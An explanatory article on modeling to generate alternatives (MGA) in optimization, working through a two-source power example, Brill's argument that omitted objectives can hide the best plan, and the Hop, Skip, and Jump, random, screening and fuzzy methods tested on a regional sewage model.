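# Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Objectives a Model Leaves Out

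## What is modeling to generate alternatives?

Modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) is a way to get several good plans from an optimization model instead of one. An optimization model is a set of formulas that describe what a planner can choose, what every workable plan must satisfy, and what the planner wants to minimize or maximize (most often, to minimize cost). A computer normally solves such a model to find the one plan with the best score. In MGA, the analyst then decides how much more than the least cost would be acceptable, and has the computer search within that limit for plans that differ as much as possible from the cheapest one and from each other. People compare this handful of plans and can weigh matters the formulas leave out, such as whether the neighbors of a planned wind farm will accept it.

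The method comes from the University of Illinois. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) tried it on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, and members of the same group also applied it to floodplains and wastewater systems. It is now widely used in energy planning, according to *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026). Researchers apply it to energy system optimization models, which choose what generation, storage and transmission to build, and how to run it, at the least total cost.

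### An example with two sources of power

Suppose a town needs 100 units of power and can buy them from two sources, X and Y. Write x for the number of units from X and y for the number from Y. A unit from X costs 10, a unit from Y costs 11, and neither source can supply more than 100. The town's problem is:

minimize 10x + 11y

subject to x + y ≥ 100, 0 ≤ x ≤ 100, 0 ≤ y ≤ 100.

The planner chooses the values of x and y, which are called the decision variables. The formula 10x + 11y is the modeled objective, and each inequality is a constraint. A plan is a pair (x, y), and the feasible set contains every plan that satisfies all the constraints. On a graph, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (100, 0), (0, 100) and (100, 100).

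Source X is cheaper, so the best plan is to buy everything there (x = 100, y = 0), at a cost of 1,000. Buying everything from Y (x = 0, y = 100) costs 1,100. Any plan that buys exactly 100 units costs 1,000 + y, so each unit the town moves from X to Y adds 1 to the cost, or 0.1% of the minimum.

Slack is the amount by which a plan's cost may exceed the least cost, and the near-optimal set contains every feasible plan within that limit. A slack of 10% sets the limit at 1,100, which admits (100, 0), (0, 100) and every mix between them. A slack of 5% sets the limit at 1,050, so y can be at most 50 and the set extends only to (50, 50). The set also includes some plans that buy more than the town needs, which might appeal to a town worried about shortages. At 10% slack, the set is a thin triangle with corners at (100, 0), (0, 100) and about (100, 9.1).

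Hajikazemi and Steinke write the same thing in general form. The model is to minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where x now stands for the whole list of decision variables, c for their costs, and A and b for the constraints. If ν* is the least cost and ε the slack, the near-optimal set is

{ x : Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)ν* }.

In the town's case, ν* = 1,000, and ε = 0.1 for a slack of 10%. Cost is now limited by a budget instead of being minimized, so the computer can minimize or maximize something else within that limit. Cost is used to set the budget because nobody is interested in excessively expensive plans, whatever else they want (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025, *ORACLE*).

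The example is a linear program, meaning that its formulas only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, so every mix of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of ways to import fuels made with electricity, uses this property to fill in the space between the plans it computes, with a slack of 10% for each pathway. Models with yes-or-no choices lack this property. If X and Y were single plants that each deliver 100 units or nothing, the example would become a mixed-integer program with three feasible plans, and only the cheapest would fall within a slack of 5%.

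The distance between two plans can be measured in decision space or in objective space. Decision space describes a plan by what it builds or buys, so (100, 0) and (0, 100) have nothing in common. Objective space describes a plan by its score, so the same two plans become 1,000 and 1,100. Two plans that buy nearly the same amounts from each source must also cost nearly the same, but two plans with the same cost can buy very different amounts. For example, the plan (50, 50) costs 1,050, and so does a plan that buys 100 units from X and about 4.5 spare units from Y. Cost alone doesn't distinguish them, although the first plan buys half its supply from Y and the second buys very little from it.

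This matters when the town has a concern that the model leaves out, such as the chance that a source fails. Under (100, 0), a failure at X leaves the town with no power. Under (50, 50), a failure at either source leaves it with half, and the town pays 5% more for that protection. Reliability is an unmodeled objective here, meaning that it matters to the people who decide but the model doesn't measure it. The model can show planners that the protection costs 50, which they wouldn't learn from the optimum alone, but it can't determine whether the protection is worth that much. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, had already argued that such omissions may put the best plan among those that a model scores as inferior.

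*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives two starker examples. One maximizes a variable x₁, where x₁ and a second variable x₂ can each be at most 100 and must sum to at least 101. (The paper prints the last inequality the wrong way round, but the solutions it lists fit only this version.) The maximum of x₁ is 100, and x₂ can then be anything from 1 to 100, so infinitely many plans are tied as optimal. For someone who also cares about x₂, the tied plans include both the best and the worst outcome, and which plan the software returns is arbitrary.

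Viens and colleagues then tilt one edge of the feasible set slightly, so that the corner at (100, 100) moves to (99, 100). Now (100, 1) is the only optimum. A planner who accepts 1% less of x₁ can have (99, 100), with a hundred times as much x₂. They chose these numbers to illustrate the point. The town gains much less, since a slack of 1% lets it move only 10 units from X to Y. How much difference a small slack makes depends on the problem, and nobody can know it without checking.

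Real models have the same parts on a much larger scale. According to Turan and colleagues, an energy system model typically has far more than 100,000 decision variables, because it covers both what to build and how to run it in every time step. Hardly anyone wants to compare plans hour by hour, so analysts describe each plan by a few totals, such as the installed capacity of each technology, and look for differences in those. If source X were forty solar farms, x would be their combined output. But two plans with the same total and farms in different places would then count as one plan, even if the dispute is about where to put the farms.

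### What a set of alternatives has to achieve

Brill, Chang and Hopkins ask for a small number of feasible plans that perform well on the modeled objectives and differ greatly from one another in the decisions they specify.

The reason to use a model at all is to make sure the alternatives are feasible. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, point out that a random choice of road links will not usually form a connected route, and that a model of a river has to preserve the way water moves. Even in the town's small problem, half of all pairs of numbers between 0 and 100 fail to supply enough power, and only about 4.5% supply enough and cost no more than 1,100. Brainstorming without a model would mostly produce plans that do not work or cost too much.

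Alternatives must perform well on the modeled objectives because those objectives still matter. The town cares about money, and (100, 100), though feasible and very reliable, costs 2,100. Hopkins and colleagues accept that an alternative will score somewhat below the best possible value, but they still prefer plans that are good by the analyst's existing standards.

People often have knowledge that they could not write down as a formula, or did not know was relevant until they saw a plan that conflicted with it. Hopkins and colleagues argue that people use this knowledge only when they compare plans that visibly differ in the respect it concerns, which is why the alternatives need to be different. A choice between (100, 0) and (97, 3) would not prompt anyone in the town to think about what happens when a source fails, but a choice between (100, 0) and (50, 50) might.

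What should count as a difference is less obvious. Hopkins and colleagues consider counting the decisions that change, but they note that a count misses the size of each change. For a reservoir, a release of 200 cubic feet per second is further from 400 than from 300. The pattern of releases can matter too. Two schedules may differ at every date yet be equally steady, so they would not help someone concerned with steadiness. They conclude that only experience with particular problems can show which differences matter. This leaves a gap in the method, because an analyst has to guess what kind of difference might matter for objectives that are, by assumption, missing from the model.

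The set of alternatives must also be small, because "a human analyst can only cope with a small number" of them, as Hopkins and colleagues write. With a slack of 10%, the town has infinitely many near-optimal plans, or 515 if power comes only in whole units. Three of these plans, (100, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 100), probably show a town council most of what it could learn from all of them. A short list also leaves people time to think, and *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* expresses the hope that it will help them come up with their own ideas, including plans not on the list.

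Energy researchers have partly moved away from the short list. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, computed 1,968 near-optimal plans for the European power system, and the earlier studies in their survey range from 9 plans to 250,500. No one will read 250,500 plans, so someone has to summarize them first, for instance as "must-haves", the investments that every near-optimal plan contains, and "must-avoids", which none of them contains. The summary still has to be short enough for a person to take in, as the list of plans did in 1981.

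### Sensitivity analysis and ranked lists

Two of the older methods for getting more than one answer from a model are easy to confuse with MGA.

Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and finds the new optimum, whereas MGA keeps the inputs fixed and looks at plans other than the optimum. In the town example, if the price of X stays at 10 and the price of Y varies, the best plan is (100, 0) whenever Y costs more than 10 and (0, 100) whenever it costs less. The mixes tie with the extremes only when Y costs exactly 10, so an analyst could try a thousand prices for Y and never see (50, 50), which a town worried about failures might well prefer. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, similarly warn that sensitivity analysis might leave a decision maker with a homogeneous set of alternatives.

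Sensitivity analysis is still needed. According to Neumann and Brown, it deals with parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into the model, while MGA deals with structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model's equations include everything that matters. They call MGA a complement to methods that vary the inputs, not a substitute. For example, if Y turns out to cost 12 instead of 11, the plan (50, 50) costs 1,100 and its premium rises from 5% to 10%, which an MGA run at a single price would not show.

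A ranked list gives the second-best solution, the third-best and so on, and each may differ from those before it in only one decision. MGA instead seeks plans that differ as much as the slack allows. The idea behind ranked lists is similar to MGA's. Hopkins and colleagues credit Bellman and Kalaba's 1960 work with the suggestion that a solution further down the list might suit the physical problem better than the one at the top. But the solutions just below the top tend to be almost the same as the best one. If the town can buy only whole units, its ten best plans run from (100, 0) to (91, 9), and all depend almost entirely on X. There are 140 plans cheaper than (50, 50) and 505 cheaper than (0, 100), so a planner working down the list would probably give up long before reaching either. The first MGA algorithm, called Hop, Skip, and Jump, minimizes the use of whatever earlier plans used.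 Here that means keeping the cost at or below 1,100 and making x as small as possible, which leads to (0, 100) in one step.

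## Why might the best plan be one that the model rejects?

In the town example, a planner who asks only for the cheapest plan never sees (50, 50), even if the town would pay for the extra protection. Researchers at the University of Illinois developed this observation into a general argument in the late 1970s, when many people doubted that optimization suited public problems at all.

### Doubts about optimization in the 1970s

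A company deciding where to build warehouses can add up the cost of the buildings and the trips between them, and look for the smallest total. A city deciding where to build schools also cares about public benefits, which are hard to express as costs. Nakamura (中村, 1988), in *公共部門計画問題への多目的数理計画手法の適用と問題点*, a Japanese survey of the debate, describes how ReVelle, Marks and Liebman handled this in 1970. They moved quantities that stand in for public benefit, such as the number of facilities or the money invested, from the objective to the constraints. An analyst could then loosen a constraint step by step and record how the result changed to find the trade-off between cost and benefit.

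Other researchers doubted that anyone could write public problems down completely. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called such problems "wicked" and the problems that science deals with "tame". They argued that nobody can describe a policy problem definitively and that a society with many values has no objective definition of equity. One trait they list, in Nakamura's summary, is that people find out what the problem was only once they have an answer to it.

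Jon Liebman, who had worked on the 1970 models and taught at Illinois, raised these doubts with optimization modelers. In *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making* (1976), he wrote that public problems are often ill-defined, with fuzzy constraints and several vague objectives, and that formal optimization was not widely accepted for solving them. According to a student's summary of the article, *assignment 1a* (2009), he compared urban firefighting, where optimization had helped, with water quality in river basins, where it had been much less effective. The summary attributes the difference to firefighting's clearer and less controversial goals.

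Sewage treatment shows why a bigger model doesn't easily solve this problem. As Nakamura explains, the right place for a treatment plant depends on the technology, the purchase of land, the quality of the water it discharges into, the order in which the pipes are laid and who pays. A simple model is unrealistic because it leaves most of this out, but a realistic one is hard to solve and its trade-offs become too complicated to help anyone decide.

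E. Downey Brill, an engineer at Illinois, responded in 1979 with *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, published in *Management Science*. He criticized both least-cost models and the newer models with several objectives because people had often built them hoping to get "the answer". He argued that this hope usually fails because the models leave out important elements of the problem and because there are many local optima, which are plans that are better than every similar plan but not necessarily the best of all.

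Brill traced the local optima to "wavy indifference functions". An indifference curve joins outcomes that a person values equally. If these curves are smooth and bend only one way, a planner can usually find the best outcome by making small changes until none helps. If the curves are wavy, the planner can get stuck at an outcome that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

For example, suppose a council can trade cost against emissions one for one, from a cost of 100 with emissions of 50 to a cost of 120 with emissions of 30. The council counts each unit of cost as 1.5 points of harm and each unit of emissions as 1 point. It also subtracts 15 points if emissions are 35 or less, because the town then qualifies for a grant. At a cost of 100, the harm is 200 points. Spending one more unit raises it to 200.5, so a planner who tries only small changes will stop at 100. But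 at a cost of 115, emissions fall to 35 and the harm is only 192.5. Nakamura points out that this can mislead planners even when the model contains every objective. He adds that a whole community's preferences probably have complicated shapes, and that they change as people learn more and as politics shifts.

Brill concluded that analysts should use models to generate alternatives, to help people evaluate and develop them, and to prompt new ideas. *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) takes the same view, quoting the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that "the purpose of computing is insight, not numbers".

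### How an omitted objective changes the ranking

The central argument is that a model can reject the best plan because it leaves out some objectives. Suppose a region has two plans for its power supply. Plan A costs 100 and emits 50 units of pollution. Plan B costs 104 and emits 52. The model includes only cost and emissions, and lower is better for both.

A plan is inferior if some other plan is at least as good on every modeled objective and better on at least one. Otherwise it is noninferior, or Pareto-optimal. Plan A beats plan B on both objectives, so B is inferior and an analyst would normally discard it.

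Now suppose residents also care about local disruption, such as closed roads and noise, which the model leaves out. On a scale where lower is better, A scores 10 for disruption and B scores 2. A is still better on cost and emissions, but B is no longer inferior because it is much better on disruption. The model's ranking was correct for cost and emissions, but it couldn't show that B was worse overall.

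Which plan is better now depends on how much people mind each problem. If units of cost, emissions and disruption are equally bad, A totals 160 and B totals 158, so B is better. If a unit of disruption is only half as bad as the others, the totals are 155 and 157, so A is better. People in the region can't choose between the plans without seeing both.

Adding an objective can make inferior plans noninferior, as happened with B. A plan that was already noninferior stays that way, because a rival that beats it on the longer list of objectives must at least match it on the shorter one. The only exception is a tie, where the rival has exactly the same scores on the old objectives and a better score on the new one. So leaving out objectives can exclude plans that are noninferior on the full list but, ties aside, never lets in plans that are inferior on it. Nakamura, summarizing Brill, states that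 most of the plans that are noninferior on the full list lie outside the smaller model's noninferior set.

This argument shows only that the best plan may be an inferior one, not that inferior plans are usually good. A plan that costs 104, emits 52 and scores 12 on disruption is worse than A on all three objectives. A plan that costs 200 would need an enormous advantage on disruption to be worth choosing. Near the optimum, a modest advantage is enough to change the ranking, which is a reason to look for alternatives there. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) gives risk and social acceptance as examples of what an energy plan might improve at a somewhat higher cost.

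### Why multiobjective optimization does not remove the difficulty

Multiobjective optimization finds the noninferior plans for several objectives at once. It might seem to solve the problem, because it doesn't reduce everything to cost. But it can only use objectives that someone has written down. Suppose the region has a third option, plan C:

| Plan | Cost (modeled) | Emissions (modeled) | Disruption (not modeled) |
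|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 104 | 52 | 2 |
| C | 110 | 40 | 9 |

A multiobjective model of cost and emissions returns A, which is cheaper, and C, which is cleaner. It leaves out B because A is better on both objectives, and changing their relative importance wouldn't change that. The region learns that it can cut emissions by 10 if it spends 10 more, but not that it could cut disruption from 10 to 2. If all three concerns count equally, the totals are 160 for A, 158 for B and 159 for C, so B, which the model left out, is the best plan.

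Chang and colleagues expect this problem to be common, because planners usually leave at least one objective out of the model. They add that many of the noninferior plans are nearly the same. In 1976, Ralph Steuer had developed a filter to pick out dissimilar plans, but it compared only their scores, not their decisions.

Computation is another difficulty. One way to find noninferior plans is to minimize one objective while holding each of the others to a series of limits. If an analyst tries ten limits for each, a problem with two objectives takes 10 runs, a problem with three takes 100, and a problem with six takes 100,000. Computers are much faster than they were in 1981, but the number of runs still grows tenfold with each added objective, and someone has to interpret the results. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling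 to generate alternatives*, consider multiobjective optimization effective when the goals are few and clearly defined, but not the best choice for more than two or three objectives or for goals that are unclear at the start.

Analysts can also combine the two methods. Chang and colleagues describe setting a limit on each modeled objective and then searching for different plans that meet all the limits. If the region accepts cost and emissions up to 5% above those of plan A, the limits are 105 for cost and 52.5 for emissions. Plan B meets both, so the search can now find it.

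### Why not add the missing objective?

In some cases, the modeler should have included disruption in the first place. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper about detecting errors in optimization models written by language models, describes a firm that plans its workforce by minimizing the total of its hiring costs, firing costs and wages over time. If the modeler forgets the firing costs, layoffs are free in the model, and the "optimal" plan may fire and rehire workers repeatedly. Since the firm can estimate what layoffs cost, the modeler should add the missing term. Generating alternatives would be a roundabout way to deal with the mistake.

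Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, take this approach much further. They studied the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a large German campus that uses about 210 GWh a year. They conducted structured interviews with eleven stakeholders from different parts of the institution to build a list of objectives, arranged from broad to specific. For each specific objective they chose a measure, ideally one they could estimate separately for each technology. They used the objectives to steer the search for alternatives, then evaluated the resulting 691 according to the stakeholders' preferences.

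Bergup and colleagues criticize ordinary MGA because the analyst decides how the alternatives should differ, usually without asking the people affected, so the results reflect those people's interests only by accident. This is a serious weakness. In the region's case, a search for plans with a different mix of power plants might or might not find one with little disruption. If people can say beforehand that they care about disruption, it makes sense to look for plans that differ in disruption. Even then, Bergup and colleagues generate many near-optimal plans instead of adding up the objectives and computing one optimum.

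Interviews are also limited to what people are able and willing to say. Brill, Chang and Hopkins wrote in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that the issues missing from a model may be "qualitative in nature, unknown, or unrevealed by decisionmakers".

Some goals are qualitative and hard to represent well with a number. Nakamura gives the example of the official guidelines for U.S. federal water projects, which told planners to consider national economic development, environmental quality, regional development and social well-being. An optimization model needs a quantity to maximize, so a planner could replace social well-being with something measurable, such as the number of households that get a new water connection. But a plan can score well on that measure and still leave people worse off in other ways.

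People may also have goals they don't want to state. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a paper on power grids, mentions that political favor is hard to define mathematically but can be a reason to prefer one plan. A mayor might like a plan because it brings jobs to a district she needs to win. She probably won't tell the modeler this, but she can choose the plan if it is on the list.

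The hardest goals to add are those nobody has thought of yet. In *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, Dubois and Ernst (2021) note that multiobjective methods leave out objectives that people don't know about in advance, whether from lack of knowledge or unconscious bias. Hopkins and colleagues had observed that people's understanding of a problem changes as they consider possible solutions. Perhaps nobody in the region mentions disruption until they see that plan A would close the main shopping street for two years.

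Once people notice the problem, the modeler can add disruption as an objective and run the model again. The improved model will probably still be missing something, so planners can combine the two approaches by writing down the goals they already know about and using alternatives to discover others.

### When can alternatives reveal an omitted goal?

Brill's argument shows only that a better plan may be among those the model rejects. People can find it by looking at alternatives only if the omitted goal varies with the model's decision variables, a plan that does well on that goal lies within the slack, and someone recognizes that plan's value.

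Suppose the region's residents are mainly worried about how the builders will treat their workers. The region will hire the builders later, in a separate process, and can hire the same firms for any of the plans. The treatment of workers doesn't depend on any decision in the model, so every alternative is equally good or bad in this respect, and comparing A with B or other plans won't help address the residents' concern.

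The goal may also depend on details that totals leave out, such as the location of each solar farm. Lombardi and colleagues report that conventional MGA studies have focused on totals and paid too little attention to where the plants go and who gains or loses, which are often the most important questions in real disputes.

The slack can also be too small. Plan B costs 4% more than plan A, so a slack of 3% excludes B. The remaining plans might all be as disruptive as A, and people could wrongly conclude that every affordable plan is that disruptive.

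An omitted constraint can cause a worse failure. In the town example, suppose the power line from source X can carry only 40 units, but the model omits this limit. With a slack of 5%, every near-optimal plan buys at least 50 units from X, so none of them can be carried out, even though they may look very different from one another.

Dubois and Ernst look for necessary conditions, which hold for every near-optimal plan. Calculating them can expose this problem. To find the least that the town must buy from X, an analyst minimizes x within the slack and gets 50. An engineer who knows about the 40-unit limit will see that none of the plans can work. If nobody knows about the limit, the result may do harm, because the town could take the agreement among the alternatives as evidence that buying at least 50 units from X is safe.

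More slack would help in this case. At 6%, the set includes only one plan that respects the limit, (40, 60), which costs 1,060. At 10%, it includes many more. But if the town's own wiring could carry only 90 units, no amount of slack would help, because no plan could deliver the 100 units the town needs. Energy models can also omit constraints like this. Lombardi and colleagues mention shortages of workers and materials, which may make it impossible to build as quickly as a least-cost plan requires.

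A good plan within the slack helps only if people can see what is good about it. If the council receives a table that lists only each plan's cost, emissions and number of wind turbines, plan B will look like a slightly worse version of plan A, and the council will probably reject it for the same reason the model did. Seeing a map of the construction sites might change their minds, as might hearing from a shopkeeper on the street that plan A would close.

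Some goals are impossible to recognize when people choose a plan. If plan A uses an insulating material that will turn out to be poisonous, and plan B doesn't, B may be much better. But if nobody knows about the poison yet, people comparing the two plans would choose B only by luck.

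## How did the first methods find different plans at similar cost?

After Brill's 1979 argument, analysts still needed a way to find a few very different plans among the thousands that a near-optimal set can contain. Some researchers had already tried. According to Chang and colleagues, Brill and Nakamura used an optimization program in 1978 to list many plans for regional sewage treatment, but most of the plans were much alike. Church and Huber looked for sets of locations that differed from the optimal set, but they did not compare the alternatives with one another, so these could still be alike. Hop, Skip, and Jump (HSJ), which Brill proposed in 1979, compares each new plan with all the earlier ones.

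### Hop, Skip, and Jump step by step

HSJ works as follows:

1. Solve the original model for the cheapest plan, and call its cost c*.
2. Choose an acceptable extra cost a, and set a target T = c* + a.
3. List every decision variable that is above zero in any plan found so far.
4. Minimize the sum of the listed variables, subject to the original constraints and to cost ≤ T.
5. Add the result to the set and go back to step 3. Stop when every variable has been on the list, or when no new plan appears.

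If K is the list, step 4 is:

minimize Σ xₖ over all k in K, subject to Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ T.

This formula pushes down the listed variables without specifying what the new plan should contain. The constraints then force other variables to take their place, which is how HSJ switches the town in the earlier example from buying everything from X to buying everything from Y.

The sum in step 4 doesn't include cost, so a solver could return a plan with useless extras as long as it stays under the cost target. Chang and colleagues therefore added the cost to the sum, multiplied by a factor so small that it only affects the choice between plans that are otherwise tied.

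### A worked case with sewage plants

Chang and colleagues tried the method on a model of a regional sewage system. The region has 15 places that produce wastewater, 12 possible sites for treatment plants, and 15 routes for interceptors, which are large sewers that carry wastewater between places. One route can run in either direction, so there are 16 possible interceptors. Each possible plant and interceptor has a yes-or-no variable for whether to build it and a continuous variable for its capacity. The model therefore has 28 variables of each kind, and it has 43 constraints. The exercise was hypothetical, but the data were realistic.

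The cheapest plan costs $1.917 million a year. With a slack of 10%, the target was $2.108 million. The analysts put only the capacities on the HSJ list, and the procedure produced three plans before it stopped:

| Plan | Annual cost | Extra cost | Plants | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.917 million | none | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | $2.076 million | 8.3% | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | $2.108 million | 10.0% | 11 | 4 |

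The second plan contains none of the first plan's nine interceptors. It has seven others, drops two of the first plan's plants and adds five. It keeps the other four plants because the constraints require them in every plan. One of the seven interceptors follows the same route as one in the first plan with the flow reversed, so people living along it would see much the same construction under either plan.

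By the third round, the list included all 16 interceptors and every plant but one. Minimizing the sum then amounted to using as little sewer capacity as possible, and the third plan treats most wastewater where it arises. It also uses the one plant not yet on the list, so every variable had now been listed and the procedure ended.

The three plans therefore run from a centralized system to a scattered one. A scattered system costs more, but Chang and colleagues suggest that it may do better on matters outside the model, such as its effect on rivers or the chance to recycle water later. Seeing all three plans, rather than only the first, would give someone a reason to consider whether recycling was worth another $191,000 a year.

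Changing the slack had effects that are hard to predict. With 5%, HSJ found four plans instead of three, but they were more alike, and the second replaced only six of the nine interceptors. With 20%, HSJ again found three plans, and the second was identical to the one at 10%. The third built a plant at all 12 sites and cost $2.125 million, about 11% above the minimum. Most of the additional allowance went unused because hardly anything was left on the list to remove.

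### How different is different?

An analyst needs a measure of distance to say that plans are "closer together". The simplest is the number of facilities that appear in one plan but not the other. By this measure, the first and second sewage plans differ in 23 of a possible 24 locations.

A count ignores the size of each change, so Chang and colleagues also describe two measures that include it. Suppose plans P, Q and R set two variables to (0, 10), (0, 0) and (5, 5). The metropolitan distance adds up the changes, so it is 0 + 10 = 10 from P to Q and 5 + 5 = 10 from P to R. The Euclidean distance is the length of a straight line between two plans. It is √(0² + 10²) = 10 from P to Q, but √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07, from P to R. The Euclidean measure therefore gives more weight to one large change than to two small ones that add up to the same amount.

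Neither measure is correct in general. People next to a plant that closes would probably call P and Q further apart, while an accountant who cares about total changes might not. Chang and colleagues tried both measures on a small land-use problem, found a similar pattern in the results, and chose the metropolitan one arbitrarily.

By that measure, the first two sewage plans are 157 cubic feet per second apart. Any two plans can differ by at most 209.6, because 52.4 cubic feet per second of wastewater can move between sites, and each unit that moves can change the capacities of two plants and two interceptors. The third plan is 110 from the first and 74 from the second. Chang and colleagues scored each new plan by its distance from the nearest earlier plan, so the third plan scores 74. At 5% slack, the second, third and fourth plans score 118, 66 and 66.

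None of these numbers measures how far apart the facilities are on a map, so moving a plant across the street counts as much as moving it across the region. The analysts also compared drawings of the plans by eye and suggested that each decision maker might want a different measure.

### Where HSJ falls short

HSJ often stops early. In the town example, the first two plans are (100, 0) and (0, 100), so both variables have been on the list and the search ends. With a slack of 10%, HSJ never returns (50, 50), the plan that would protect the town best if a source failed. It does return that plan with a slack of 5%, but only because the lower limit happens to stop the search there.

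The results also depend on the starting plan. Suppose source X can supply only 50 units. The cheapest plan is now (50, 50), at a cost of 1,050, and both variables are on the list from the start. Their sum is 100 for every plan that buys exactly what the town needs, so minimizing it doesn't favor any of those plans. Buying everything from Y costs 1,100, only 4.8% more, but HSJ would find this plan only by luck. A model whose cheapest plan uses a little of everything would have the same problem.

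Chang and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The analyst can list only the variables with large values, or run HSJ again from another starting plan. In the sewage case, three starting plans led to ten plans in total.

Another weakness is that the sum in step 4 depends on units. Suppose the cheapest plan has 60 megawatts of gas plants and 200 megawatt-hours of batteries, and the slack is enough to replace half of either one but not half of both. Replacing half the gas plants lowers the sum by 30, and replacing half the batteries lowers it by 100, so HSJ replaces batteries. If the modeler had measured batteries in gigawatt-hours, replacing half of them would lower the sum by only 0.1, and HSJ would replace gas plants instead. The modeler can correct for this with scaling factors, but choosing them requires deciding how much each kind of difference matters, which Chang and colleagues point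 out is difficult before seeing any alternatives.

The choice of variables can change the outcome even when units are not a problem. Chang and colleagues repeated the 10% sewage run with the yes-or-no variables on the list instead of the capacities. The first two plans were the same as before, but the third was almost a copy of the first. It treated one place's wastewater on site instead of piping it to a neighbor, so the distance between the two plans was only 20 cubic feet per second.

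Each of the 15 places needs either its own plant or a sewer leading away, so every plan has at least 15 facilities. Only one plant had not yet appeared on the list. Any plan that built this plant and had exactly 15 facilities scored 14, the lowest possible, whether it was centralized or scattered. The small cost term then selected the cheapest of these plans, which was nearly the original. Summing capacities had worked better because sending wastewater elsewhere uses sewer capacity as well as plant capacity, so the sum fell whenever a plan treated wastewater where it was produced.

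Chang and colleagues also tried maximizing the variables that earlier plans had left at zero. This rewards waste, even though it sounds like the same idea. In one plan, a sewer carried 7.9 cubic feet per second from one place to another, and a second sewer carried 1.0 back. The return flow only made the plan look different.

### Random objectives, screening and fuzzy limits

Chang and colleagues developed three other methods and ran them on the same sewage problem.

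In the random method, the computer picks a few variables at random and maximizes their sum within the cost limit. This is much more efficient than picking plans at random, because the solver makes sure that every result is feasible and within the limit. By one estimate, a random choice among the 4,095 possible combinations of plant sites would give a good plan about once in 128 tries. Someone who knew which four plants were compulsory would have only 255 combinations to choose from and would succeed about once in eight tries.

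The analysts ran the random method ten times, each time maximizing the sum of four capacities picked at random from the 28. Two runs used different sets of capacities but gave the same plan, so there were nine distinct plans. The random method doesn't need a starting plan, and the analyst can run it as many times as they like. But it doesn't take into account the plans already found, and each capacity had about a 21% chance of never being picked in ten runs. When the analysts minimized the random sums instead, the plans were about as different and contained fewer pointless sewers.

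The second method combines branch and bound with screening. Branch and bound is a standard way to solve problems with yes-or-no choices. The solver settles the choices one at a time, like following the branches of a tree, and abandons any branch that can't lead to an acceptable plan. Along the way it finds many plans that are feasible but not optimal. Chang and colleagues kept all 32 that were within the 10% target. A second program then calculated the distance between every pair and ranked the plans from most to least different, and the analysts took the top ten.

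Screening can only choose from the plans the solver happened to find. Eight pairs among the 32 plans had identical plant sites, and some of these pairs differed only in where one place's wastewater went. The solver also stopped following a branch once it had found a plan with whole-number choices there, so it could miss good alternatives further along.

The third method, fuzzy HSJ, replaces the strict cost limit with a gradual one. Satisfaction with cost is 1 at $1.917 million and falls steadily to 0 at $2.108 million. Satisfaction with difference is 1 if the new plan reuses no capacity from earlier plans and falls to 0 if it reuses 119 cubic feet per second. The solver maximizes whichever satisfaction is lower, so it can't gain much on one by giving up everything on the other. If s is the lower satisfaction and r is the reused capacity, the problem is:

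maximize s

subject to r + 119s ≤ 119, cost + 191,000s ≤ 2,108,000 and the original constraints.

The second plan had an s of about 0.5 and cost $2.010 million. Ordinary HSJ had found the same plan with a slack of 5%. Fuzzy HSJ produced five plans, although the fifth was much like the third. The analyst no longer has to choose a single cutoff but must choose two scales, which matter just as much. When the cost scale ran to $2.3 million, the method produced only three plans.

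| Method | Distinct plans | Highest extra cost | Computer time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJ, 10% slack | 3 | 10.0% | 2.72 seconds |
| Random objectives | 9 | 5.3% | 2.36 seconds |
| Branch and bound with screening | 10, chosen from 32 | at most 6.2% | 1.83 seconds |
| Fuzzy HSJ | 5 | 7.5% | not reported |

HSJ gave the largest differences for the second and third plans, but then it stopped. The random method kept producing considerably different plans, while the screened plans were more alike. Running HSJ from three starting plans gave a set about as varied as the random one. HSJ's plans cost the most on average, $2.034 million compared with $1.980 million for the random ones, because HSJ used nearly all of the slack. The differences in computing time were too small to matter, even on a university mainframe around 1980.

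The methods also varied the plans in different ways. The HSJ plans differed in how centralized the system was. The random plans had similar numbers of plants and sewers but put them in different places. The screened plans tended to keep part of the system fixed and rearrange the rest. A council worried about recycling might learn most from the HSJ plans, and one worried about which neighborhood gets a plant might learn more from the random ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that any of these differences might be useful, which is a good reason to use more than one method. But they tested only one small problem and warn that the results may not hold for others. They also note that none of the methods is guaranteed to find the most different plans that exist.

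### Land use and floodplains

The 1982 paper *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* demonstrated HSJ on a linear land-use model with several objectives, each with a target. The resulting plans met the targets but had drastically different patterns of land use, judged by eye and by simple measures. The paper presents this as an illustration of what the method can do, not as a test of whether planners choose better with it.

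Chang and colleagues also mention a hypothetical land-use test from 1979, in which the alternatives differed on an issue the analysts had left out of the model. Such a difference is closer to the purpose of MGA than a difference in decisions alone. But the analysts already knew about the issue, so the test couldn't show how often the method would expose one nobody had thought of.

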